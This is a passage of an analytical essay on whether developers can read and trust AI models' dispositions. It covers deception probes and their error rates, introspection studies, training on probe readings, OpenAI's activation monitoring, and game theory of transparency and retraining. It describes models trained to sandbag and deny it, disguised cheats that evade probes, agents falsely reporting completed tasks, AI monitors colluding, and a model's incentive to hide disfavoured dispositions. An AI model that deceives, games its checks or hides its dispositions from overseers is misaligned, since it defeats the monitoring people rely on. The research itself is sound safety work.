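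Zare proposes a test for stability. Researchers would temporarily push a model's state away from its usual pattern, then see whether the model returns to appropriate behavior in situations that don't repeat the original instructions. They would compare it with a second model that behaves identically in ordinary tests but learned to do so differently, for example by responding to cues that it was being evaluated. If both recovered equally well, researchers would have learned nothing about their dispositions from the test. Recovery wouldn't prove good character either, because a bad disposition can be just as stable.

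Models can acquire lasting tendencies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to do badly on purpose on mathematics questions in English and to deny it. On questions unlike those in training, such as a mathematics problem disguised as a hedge fund interview puzzle, the models reasoned about underperforming 94 percent of the time. Zare also cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which hidden harmful behaviors survived later safety training. In these examples, researchers deliberately gave the models a tendency to deceive or do harm. None of these studies shows a model with a comparable tendency to keep an agreement it would gain by breaking.

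### How often deception probes are right

Developers can't yet find a conscience in a model, but they can use probes to look for lies. A probe's error rates are the share of lies it misses and the share of honest answers it wrongly flags. Researchers often combine these into a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

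In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a simple probe detected at least 96 percent of lies while flagging 1 percent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's cutoff, and after they corrected it, the probe detected 73.2 percent of lies. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, about one in 15 answers flagged by the corrected probe would be a lie.

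Cooney and colleagues also compared models prompted to lie with models trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. The same type of probe fell from 85 percent on prompted lies to 52 percent on trained ones. A new probe, which reads the model's state while the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 81 to 65 percent. People in the conversation experiments managed about 60 percent, and the trust game required 75.

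Another AI system that read the models' written reasoning scored 82 percent. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that were evident in the reasoning, which favored this method.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with larger probes and 163,016 training transcripts. They tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, by asking each about a goal it had and about goals it didn't have. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. They used only lies that a monitor could spot in the written reasoning, although the probes didn't see that reasoning. They also tried a simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to answer that it lied with how likely it is to deny it. Its median AUROC was 0.913, about the same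 as their probe's 0.908.

The eighth model shows the difference between detecting a lie and detecting a disposition. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers toward a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, but it behaved normally with customers on the free plan. The probe flagged 94 percent of the model's false denials to business customers and 2 percent of honest denials. It also flagged only 2 percent of the same denials when the model made them to free customers.

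Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free-tier customer, so there would be no lie to detect. But a developer who tested only that setting would learn nothing about how the model treats businesses. A partner needs to know what the model will do in the next conversation, and the probe detects what is active in the current one.

If the trustor in the trust game hands his money to every trustee the probe clears, the probe's accuracy determines how much each type of trustee earns. Bound trustees average 2 euros times the share of them it clears, and selfish trustees average 6 euros times the share of them it wrongly clears.

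| Where the error rates come from | Cheats caught | Honest flagged | Bound trustees average | Selfish trustees average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted lies, corrected cutoff | 73.2% | 1% | €1.98 | €1.61 |
| Bird Labs model, business setting | 94% | 2% | €1.96 | €0.36 |
| Bird Labs model, free setting | 2% | 2% | €1.96 | €5.88 |

Bound trustees earn more than selfish ones in the first two rows, because the probe misses fewer than about a third of the selfish trustees. In the third row, selfish trustees earn three times as much as bound ones. These error rates are for detecting lies, so applying them to trustees assumes that the probe would detect a disposition equally well.

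A probe can also have a high AUROC but a low detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on records of AI agents that had falsely reported completing a task. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 7 of 37 such agents when it flagged 1 percent of honest turns, and 21 of 37 when it flagged 2 percent. If errors on different turns are independent, a 1 percent false alarm rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 18 percent of honest 20-turn tasks. The probe also never read the agents' own internal states. The agents were Google's Gemini models, but the researchers ran the records through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read its activations, so the probe's evidence about the agents came only from their records.

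Probes may improve with more varied training examples. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, traces their failures to narrow training data and reports an AUROC of about 0.98 on unfamiliar writing styles after the training texts included a range of styles. But *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that different kinds of deception require different probes. A single general probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind would have improved it by 0.108. Developers may therefore need to know what kind of deception to expect before they choose a probe.

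### Asking the model

A developer could also ask a model about its internal state. The answer alone is like the trustee's promise in the trust game, because the model can give it whether or not it is true. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes. The model also must not have inferred the report from its own earlier output, and the report must come from some representation of the state rather than a direct translation of the state into words.

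Researchers test a model's introspective awareness by steering it with a concept and asking whether it notices anything unusual. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the Claude models in public use almost never reported a concept when researchers had not added one, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were best at noticing the added concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the model noticed 242 of 500 concepts at least 32 percent of the time.

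The answers also depend heavily on how researchers ask. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reported added concepts 0.3 percent of the time. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percent. The model contained the information even without the document, but by default it answered that nothing had happened.

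Some apparent successes may not be introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) finds that, in the tests it examines, a simple probe given only the model's input does as well as the model, so the model may not be reading its internal state. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), none of eight open-weight models could detect when researchers had altered their internal states. The researchers tried a probe on two of the models, and in both it detected the change more often than chance.

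Ferrara's pain direction shows the sharpest contrast between internal measurements and self-reports. It made Qwen2.5-32B much more likely to delete the user's photographs, and a probe could distinguish it from sadness with 98 to 100 percent balanced accuracy. Yet when Ferrara asked the model what had changed, its answers did not mention pain in any of 2,880 trials. Two smaller models also failed to report pain at first, but after brief training on 80 tasks, their answers identified the state correctly on every new task.

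## What happens when a developer trains a model on such readings?

If Frank is right, natural selection favored people partly for what others could read in their faces. A developer can do the same deliberately by making a probe's output part of the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can then get a better reading from the probe by cheating less, or by continuing to cheat in a way the probe doesn't flag, which would make it a mimic. The probe scores both the same, so the outcome depends on what else affects the reward and on which behavior the model happens to try.

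### A simple calculation

Suppose cheating raises a model's reward by *g*, and each flag from the probe lowers it by *P*. Training could produce an honest model, which the probe wrongly flags with probability *f*; a model that cheats openly, which it flags with probability *d*; or one that disguises its cheating, which it flags with probability *d′*. The disguise lowers the reward by *k*, perhaps because it makes the answers slightly worse. The following values are invented for illustration: *g* = 1, *P* = 5, *f* = 0.05, *d* = 0.9, *d′* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.2.

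| Type of model | Average reward | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | −*fP* | −0.25 |
| Open cheat | *g* − *dP* | −3.5 |
| Disguised cheat | *g* − *k* − *d′P* | 0.3 |

Honesty earns the highest reward only if

*g* < (*d* − *f*)*P* and *g* − *k* < (*d′* − *f*)*P*.

The first condition holds because 1 is less than 4.25. The second fails because 0.8 is more than 0.25, so the disguised cheat does best.

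This probe has a balanced accuracy of 92.5 percent against open cheats, which is better than most of the probes described earlier. But a developer who tests a probe before training measures *d*, the share of open cheats it flags, and the result here depends on *d′*, the share of disguised cheats it flags. The probe would only have to flag more than 21 percent of disguised cheats for training to favor honesty.

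An obvious remedy is a larger penalty. The table shows how far the disguised cheat's reward is above the honest model's.

| Penalty (*P*) | *d′* = 0.10 | *d′* = 0.05 | *d′* = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | −4.2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

In the first column, a penalty above 16 makes honesty the better policy. In the second, the probe flags disguised cheats as often as honest models, so both lose the same amount whatever the penalty. In the third, the probe flags honest models more often than disguised cheats, so a larger penalty puts honesty at a greater disadvantage.

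A larger penalty can also encourage a model to give vague answers. At *P* = 20, false alarms lower an honest model's average reward by 1. If vague answers lowered average reward by only 0.5 and never triggered a flag, a vague model would get a higher reward than an honest one.

The developer could also reduce what the model gains by cheating or increase what it loses by disguising the cheating. With the original penalty of 5, honesty earns the most if *g* is below 0.45 or *k* is above 0.75. Training might also never find disguised cheating, even if it would earn the most.

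### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when this kind of training produces honest models. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

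Cundy and Gleave imagine a developer with two groups of people to label answers. Cheap labelers prefer a lie if they don't notice it, while expensive labelers can spot lies and prefer the truth. To save money, the developer trains a probe on a small set of expensive labels and sends the expensive labelers only the answers the probe flags. In the experiment, Cundy and Gleave used 5 percent of the examples to train a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model. For the rest, they simulated labels that gave 2 to a lie the probe missed, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie the probe caught.

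In the terms used above, a successful lie earns 1 more than the truth, and a flag subtracts 3. False alarms don't lower the payoff for honest answers, because an expensive labeler clears them. The truth is therefore worth 1 and a lie is worth 2 minus three times its chance of being caught, so lying is better only if that chance is below one third.

Cundy and Gleave compared two methods of training on these labels. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and a second network trained on the labels scores them. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. In DPO, the model learns directly from the labeled pairs, without writing answers during training.

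| Method | Lies in the dataset that the probe caught | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The second row is the most informative. A lie with a 57 percent chance of getting caught is worth only 0.29, so a model that lied the way the dataset did would have done better to tell the truth. But the probe missed almost all the lies the trained model told, because the 57 percent measured *d*, and training had produced lies with a much lower *d′*.

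With GRPO, the share of lies in the trained model's answers jumped above 85 percent when the probe caught fewer than about 70 to 75 percent of the lies in the dataset. With DPO, the share rose gradually as the probe got worse, and stayed below 25 percent at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. A model trained with GRPO gets feedback on each of its own attempts, so it can learn which lies score well, while a model trained with DPO mostly learns how often the labels favor lying.

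GRPO also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model. When the probe caught about 70 percent of lies, a stronger penalty reduced lying toward zero, while with a weak one about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies. If the reference model is honest, the penalty works like a higher *k*, because a disguised cheat has to move further from the reference than an honest model does. If the reference model is dishonest, the penalty would have the opposite effect.

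When the probe caught about 90 percent of lies, the strength of this penalty mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave think the scoring network had seen too few successful lies to learn to score them higher. When they gave GRPO a more powerful scoring network, the trained models generally lied more at the same detection rate. Some of the honesty in these experiments may therefore have come from limits in the training, and better training could remove it.

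Cundy and Gleave conclude that using lie detectors in this way is safest if the detector catches more than 90 percent of relevant lies, training involves little exploration and the model stays close to an honest reference. They also recommend keeping other monitors out of the training. Many of the lies told by the model in the second row scored below the probe's cutoff but still higher than truthful answers. A lower cutoff could have caught them but would have raised more false alarms.

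Few of the probes described earlier would meet the 90 percent standard. The one tested on the Bird Labs model met it with business customers but not with free users.

How far these results apply to larger models is unclear. Cundy and Gleave used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size. They expect probes to be more accurate in larger models, but they also expect larger scoring networks to learn which lies succeed from fewer examples. Developers of reasoning models also tend to use weaker penalties for diverging from the reference model. The experiment used only one dataset, and its models had already been trained for honesty.

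### Using probes as the reward

In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the probe affected only the labels. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) put probe scores directly into the reward. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and they wanted to reduce hallucinations, or false claims stated as fact, in Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-12B-IT.

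The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, check claims in Gemma's long answers, and trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings of whether the text was readable and on topic.

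The full system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also wrote 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose among them. Without any training, the original model hallucinated roughly 31 percent less when it had the same monitoring and inserted corrections. Much of the benefit therefore came from monitoring the model with probes rather than from training it on their scores.

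Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had found an easier way to avoid flags. Its answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't become vaguer. Its results on standard tests were also similar. The probes still worked when applied to the trained model's own activations, although this comparison used only one training run.

The result may be good partly because Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the activations of an unchanged copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore raise its reward only by writing something different, not just by changing its internal state. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model. So neither experiment tests the most direct form of training on readings, in which the probe reads the network being trained.

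Another reason may be that hallucinating brings little reward. If *g* is 0 in the earlier calculation, the disguised cheat averages −0.7 and the honest model −0.25, so the honest model does better even when the probe misses 90 percent of disguised cheats. Gemma could also earn a reward by admitting a mistake when it didn't know the right answer. A trustee holding 6 euros can't gain by being honest in this way, because honesty costs her 4 of them.

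Prasad and colleagues say that their precautions worked in this case but that further training might change the result. Cundy and Gleave mention that Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, by using a probe to penalize it. Papadatos and Freedman used a mild form of optimization, choosing the best of several answers.

### Audits, or training under conditions

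One argument for training on readings is that it costs less. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 steps of training with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000, whereas their probes cost about $3,800. Cundy and Gleave think optimizing against a monitor is generally unwise, but they expect developers to adopt similar methods to save money. Their recommendations are meant to make the practice less risky.

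Other developers and researchers want to keep some readings out of training so that they remain useful as evidence. They have mostly discussed this about a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI has warned that directly supervising this reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. On September 29, 2026, the company published reinforcement learning guidelines that recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

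The same guidelines recommend penalizing models that exploit their test environments. A penalty for the act itself lowers *g* without rewarding a clean reading, so it doesn't favor disguise over honesty. But the grader must recognize the act, and developers want to read internal states partly because graders sometimes can't.

OpenAI accidentally broke its own rule by letting graders see the chain of thought while training some recent models. It found no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough of this pressure would make models harder to monitor, and it has kept its policy. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. These accidents are some evidence that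 a small amount of training on a reading doesn't ruin it.

OpenAI also uses probes to monitor models during training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers check activations at every token the model writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The system adds about 20 percent to the compute needed to run the monitored models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September the system flagged a model in less than 15 minutes after it reached the live internet during training. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

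Here a flag leads to an investigation rather than a lower reward, so the audit lets disguised cheats through but doesn't create them. Suppose that 60 percent of training runs produce an honest model, 30 percent an open cheat and 10 percent a disguised cheat. The developer runs the probe from the first calculation once on each finished model and discards any it flags. Of the models that pass, 83 percent are honest, 13 percent are disguised cheats and 4 percent are open cheats. Repeating the process until a model passes gives the same percentages, because the flags from one run don't affect the next.

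An audit can also combine many readings of the same model. Suppose a probe flags an honest model in 5 percent of test cases and a disguised cheat in 20 percent. One reading is weak evidence, but in 100 cases the honest model should get about 5 flags and the disguised cheat about 20. If the errors are independent, a cutoff of 12 flags would separate them nearly every time.

Auditing a model with these readings can become a way of training on them. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until the flags stop is selecting for a clean reading, although much more slowly than an algorithm would. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving labelers a probe as a deception alarm also amounts to training on it, because their labels then depend on what it flags. A developer who wants to use readings only for audits therefore has to keep them from labelers as well as graders.

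Developers can also check whether training has made their models harder to read. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that during training, the company tests how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behavior. Outside assessors have begun related work there. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will examine the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and that Goodfire will monitor training runs.

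The evidence favors keeping at least some probes out of training. Training on a probe's readings can work if the probe also detects the forms of cheating the model might learn during training, but a developer can't use that same probe to check whether it does.

### Training models to hide emotion

A developer might also want to train a model not to sound desperate or angry. Sofroniew and colleagues advise against training models to suppress emotional expression, because the model might keep the underlying representations and learn to mask them, and this learned deception could spread to other situations. They prefer models that express such states visibly.

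If one emotion produces both the act and the sign, as the common-cause defense of Frank holds, training that penalizes the sign can succeed by weakening the emotion or by breaking its link to the sign. When steered toward "desperate", Claude sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm, so the link is already unreliable and might be easy to weaken further. Sofroniew and colleagues present this as a possibility, but their steering experiments don't test the effect of training against emotional language.

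Their other suggestions target the state itself. For example, developers could teach a model not to associate failed software tests with desperation, or choose pretraining texts that show people staying calm under pressure. They could also watch for spikes in the "desperate" reading during training or use, and examine the model's output more closely when one occurs.

Training already changes these states even when nobody intends it to. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the later stages of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. They measured the model's internal vectors, so the change was not only in its tone. If the developer had rewarded the model for low "exasperated" readings, the same measurement would be weaker evidence that the state had changed.

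### Does the human outcome carry over?

People have long faced pressure from other people's judgments, and many are honest even when nobody is watching. Some people hope that AI training could have a similar result. Nate Soares, one of the proposers of functional decision theory, describes this hope and rejects it in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). The hopeful argument is that people can detect cheats and those who don't really care about them, so such people do worse. On this view, psychopaths have not taken over the population, so caring about others in a way they can verify must be an advantage. An AI that grows up among people who reward kindness might therefore also come to care.

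The experiments on strangers already weaken this argument, because people read each other too poorly for detection alone to explain why honesty survives at the stakes in those games.

Soares's first objection is that kindness is only one way to win trust. An agent could also have a record of honesty, or "be cognitively legible", meaning that others can see how it thinks. Legibility could replace kindness because, as *Translucent Players* describes, even a straightforward maximizer cooperates if he expects his partner to notice a decision to cheat. But he cheats when nobody can see his plans. Training on readings could similarly produce a model that is honest only in situations that resemble those in which a probe affected its reward.

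He also argues that human kindness depends on many details that could have turned out differently, such as how long patience lasts and what kinds of cheating people notice. Empathy may depend on people understanding others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain is painful. An AI built differently could respond to the same incentives without developing empathy.

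Critics of this argument reply that developers don't need to repeat human evolution. They could try to build the useful parts of present-day human minds into AI directly, whatever accidents produced them. Some also think learning during a person's life is a better comparison for AI training than evolution.

The emotion study gives this reply some support. Claude's emotion vectors come largely from pretraining on human writing, so the model didn't have to develop concepts of guilt and compassion from nothing. But a model can have a concept of compassion without being moved by it. The study also found patterns that make Claude more likely to blackmail someone, so a model that copies human emotions may copy harmful ones too.

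Soares's last objection is that an AI might lose its kindness when it starts to examine its own goals and resolve conflicts among them. If it notices that it is kind only to people it can see, it might drop the kindness instead of extending it to everyone. The reply is that an agent that already values other people has a reason to resolve such conflicts in a way that protects this value. MacIntosh made a similar point about preferences for cooperation. But the reply works only once the value is strong enough to guide the agent's reflection, and Soares is worried about an AI that has only partly picked up kindness, as a habit that happened to earn rewards.

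### How selection and gradient descent find mimics

Once mimics exist, they spread in much the same way under selection and under training. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's answers is a disguised lie, and each round of training multiplies the odds of such a lie by 1.1. After 97 rounds, about half of the answers are disguised lies. The same arithmetic applies to a gene whose carriers leave 10 percent more offspring than everyone else.

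In evolution, the first mimic arises through a random mutation. If the right mutation occurs once in a million births, a population with 10,000 births per generation will take about 100 generations on average to produce it, and even a useful mutation usually disappears by chance. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, instead calculates how to change all the weights together to make the rewarded answers more likely. A language model's earlier training text also includes many descriptions of people hiding what they did, so the model may produce some disguised answers before this training begins.

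In reinforcement learning, gradient descent can reinforce only answers that the model produces, which helps to explain Cundy and Gleave's results. If the penalty for open cheating makes the model honest before it has produced a disguised answer, it may never learn to disguise its cheating, even though doing so would get a higher reward. A strong pull toward an honest reference model makes it less likely to learn this.

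Human readers and probes also respond differently to mimics. In Heller and Mohlin's model, the ability to deceive and the ability to detect deception evolve together, and people often cheated by mimics would have had fewer descendants. A probe stays the same throughout a training run unless the developer replaces it, so a disguise that fools it early in the run will keep working until the end. But the developer can return to a copy of the model saved before the mimic appeared, train a new probe on examples of what went wrong, and restart training.

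## Is it enough that only one side can be read?

In Frank's and Gauthier's accounts, the parties read each other. An AI developer can read a model, but the model's only information about the developer comes from its training and the text it is given.

In the trust game, reading only one side is enough if the developer is the trustor and the model is the trustee. The developer needs to know whether the model will return the money, but the model already holds the 6 euros when it chooses, so it doesn't need any information about the developer.

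Reading only one side is not enough in the prisoner's dilemma. With Frank's payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0, a selfish developer who sees that the model is about to cooperate will defect and get 6 instead of 4. A model that is a constrained maximizer will defect too if it can't tell what kind of developer it faces and expects a selfish one. Both then get 2, and a better probe of the model wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the developer.

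The same problem arises when the developer acts last. Suppose a developer asks a model to reveal that it has been sabotaging its work, and promises a reward. The model is now the trustor. If staying silent is worth 3 to the model and the reward is worth 4, it should speak only if it thinks the chance of getting the reward is above three quarters. The developer needs an outside way to make its promise believable, such as a contract, a deposit or a reputation.

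### When reading costs something

Even where one-sided reading is enough, the developer may not always want to pay for it. Suppose honored trust gives each side 1, betrayal gives the model 2 and the developer −*L*, and refusing to deal gives both 0. The developer can pay *c* for a perfect reading, and then trusts the model only if the reading shows that the model will honor that trust. The developer's payoff comes first in each cell.

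| Developer's choice | Model honors trust | Model betrays trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust without reading | 1, 1 | −*L*, 2 |
| Read first | 1 − *c*, 1 | −*c*, 0 |
| Refuse | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the model never betrayed, the developer would stop reading it to save resources, and the model could then gain by betraying. Any equilibrium with trust must therefore be mixed, with each side randomizing its choice so that the other has nothing to gain by changing.

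Let *b* be the chance that the model betrays. Trusting without reading earns the developer (1 − *b*) − *bL* on average, and reading first earns (1 − *b*) − *c*. These are equal when

*b* = *c*/*L*.

If *L* is 2 and *c* is 0.1, the model betrays 5 percent of the time. That 5 percent could describe one model that occasionally cheats, or a training process that produces one cheat in every 20 models. The model gets 1 by honoring trust. If it betrays, it gets 2 when the developer doesn't read it and 0 when the developer does, so betrayal also averages 1 if the developer reads half the time. In this equilibrium the developer averages 0.85 and the model 1, whereas both would get 0 if reading were impossible.

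A lower reading cost reduces betrayal but not how often the developer reads. If the cost falls to 0.02, the model betrays 1 percent of the time, but the developer still reads half the time, because the reading rate depends on how much the model gains from betrayal. If the model's payoff from betrayal were 10 instead of 2, the developer would have to read 90 percent of the time. Some cheating remains, as it did with Frank's scrutiny cost.

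The developer could do better by committing to read 51 percent of the time. If the model were sure the developer would do this, betrayal would be worth only 0.98 to the model, and it would always honor trust. The developer would then average about 0.95. But once the model never betrays, each reading wastes 0.1, so the developer has a reason to break its commitment. The model also can't check how often the developer reads.

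If readings contain errors, the developer has to read more often. When a reading catches a share *d* of betrayals and never flags an honest model, the developer has to read with probability 1/(2*d*), or 62.5 percent of the time if *d* is 80 percent. If *d* is below 50 percent, as it is for some current probes, even reading every time can't deter this model.

### Simulating the other player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes this kind of game in general. In its main example, Alice considers letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000, including all her savings. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do.

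In the equilibrium with trust, Bobble defects 7 percent of the time, which is again the cost of reading divided by the loss from betrayal. Alice simulates Bobble five times out of six, because Bobble's temptation to defect is larger than the model's in the previous example. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulation is cheap enough, a similar improvement is possible whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other.

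But mistrust can also last. In the earlier example, suppose the developer thinks the model betrays more than 90 percent of the time. The developer would find an honest model too rarely to justify the 0.1 cost of reading, so it refuses to deal. The model then gains nothing by being honest. Kovařík and colleagues show that this kind of equilibrium persists even when simulation is free, but disappears if someone pays the reader to simulate.

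Reading can also make both sides worse off. In another of their examples, two people could start a business worth 100 to each and put the profit in an account that one protects with a password. If the other could simulate the first person's choice of password, he would steal the money. The first person would expect this and never join the business.

A third example shows how reading can hurt the reader alone. The reader chooses a row and the other player chooses a column.

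| Reader's choice | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without reading, the other player always does better by choosing left, so the reader chooses down. If the reader can see the choice first, the other player can choose right, knowing that the reader's best response is up. The other player's payoff rises from 1 to 2 and the reader's falls from 2 to 1. Being readable lets the other player commit, just as a visible temper helps the responder in the ultimatum game.

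The results assume that simulation is perfectly reliable and predicts even random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers a reader who learns only the probabilities of those choices. In the developer's game with *L* = 2, trusting is worthwhile if the model honors trust more than two thirds of the time. A model could therefore let the developer see that it betrays just under a third of the time and still be trusted. The developer would gain almost nothing from the deal, and would lose money after paying for the reading.

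Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the AI can't tell the sandbox from reality and that nobody changes its code after sharing it. These conditions may be hard to meet with capable models.

### When both players can see something

Earlier theories of transparency mostly assume that each side can read the other. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) starts from the same idea as *Translucent Players*, that others may respond if a player changes her strategy. In its example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward *r*, and being sued costs *p*. Each firm believes that its decision to sue would leak with probability *ε*, and that the other firm would then sue too. Neither sues if *pε* is greater than *r*. If *r* is 1 and *p* is 20, a leak probability above 5 percent is enough to deter both firms.

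Their main theorem identifies which strategies are possible when each player is rational, believes the others would stay rational even if she switched strategies, believes that the others believe the same, and so on. Players can rule out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than another strategy's worst possible payoff. They then apply the same test to the strategies that remain. In Frank's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can bring 4 and defecting can bring as little as 2, so cooperation passes the test. Defection passes too, so under the theorem rational players may either cooperate or defect.

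In a trust game, only the trustee needs to believe that she might be seen. A model that thinks the developer probably reads its plans has a reason to be honest, even if the developer has stopped reading them.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a stronger form of transparency, in which players submit programs that, like Danielson's, can read each other. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. For example, CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. If one player submitted a different program, the remaining CliqueBot would defect, so that player could do no better than mutual defection.

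Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself. Halpern and Pass point out that he assumes everyone knows everyone's program. The theorem also allows unfair outcomes. With Frank's payoffs, each player can guarantee itself 2, so two programs could sustain an outcome where one player averages 5 and the other only 2.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that CliqueBot is fragile, since two such programs would defect against each other if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. Later programs respond to what the opponent will do rather than how it is written. One of these, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length limit, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two DupocBots find such proofs, and so cooperate, if the limit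 is high enough. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that simulate each other instead. Each has a small chance of acting without running a simulation, which avoids the endless loop that Danielson's programs faced.

These results apply more naturally to two AI systems than to a model and a company. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) considers programs that each have different, partial information about the other. A program that learns nothing about its opponent is effectively choosing an action in the ordinary game, which is close to the model's position when it faces a developer.

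Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency led to more cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma experiments. But they see this as a possible danger, because AIs that are supposed to monitor each other could cooperate against the people relying on them. A developer may therefore want to read its models while keeping them from reading one another.

### A reader who can rewrite

Someone who sees anger in another person's face can try to calm them down but can't remove their temper, whereas a developer who finds an unwelcome disposition in a model can retrain it. So whether a model's commitment still binds depends on whether the developer wants to keep it.

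A model's promise to its developer can be binding even though the developer could train away the model's tendency to keep its word. People can normally release others from promises made to them, and a debt is binding even though the lender could cancel it. If the developer benefits from the model's tendency to keep its word, it has no reason to remove it.

Promises to other people are less secure. Suppose a model promises a user to keep a secret, and probes show that the promise is sincere. If the developer later wants the secret, it can retrain the model to reveal it. The user therefore has to trust the developer as well as the model. Retraining for an unrelated purpose could also weaken the model's discretion.

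Threats are much less likely to survive, because they work by making the other side give something up. In the 4-euro ultimatum game, a responder's visible temper costs the proposer 1 euro per game. If the responder is a model and the proposer can remove its temper by retraining it for 500 euros, the proposer recovers that money after 500 games. Schelling's house seller had to pay a third party to call off the buyer's bet, but a developer can retrain a model without anyone's agreement. The model can't protect its temper by hiding it, because a threat only works if the other side can see it.

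A closed-weight model that refuses to help build a weapon is committed as far as ordinary users are concerned, because they can't change its weights. The developer may want this refusal and protect it against users' attempts to get around it. But if the developer wants the model to do the refused task, the refusal holds only while removing it is more trouble than the task is worth, or while laws, staff or auditors prevent the change. With an open-weight model, users can remove the refusal themselves.

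These differences give a model that pursues its own goals a reason to show the dispositions its developer likes and hide the rest. A developer could reduce that incentive by promising not to retrain a model because of what it reveals, but only if the model believes the promise.

### Making a developer's promises credible

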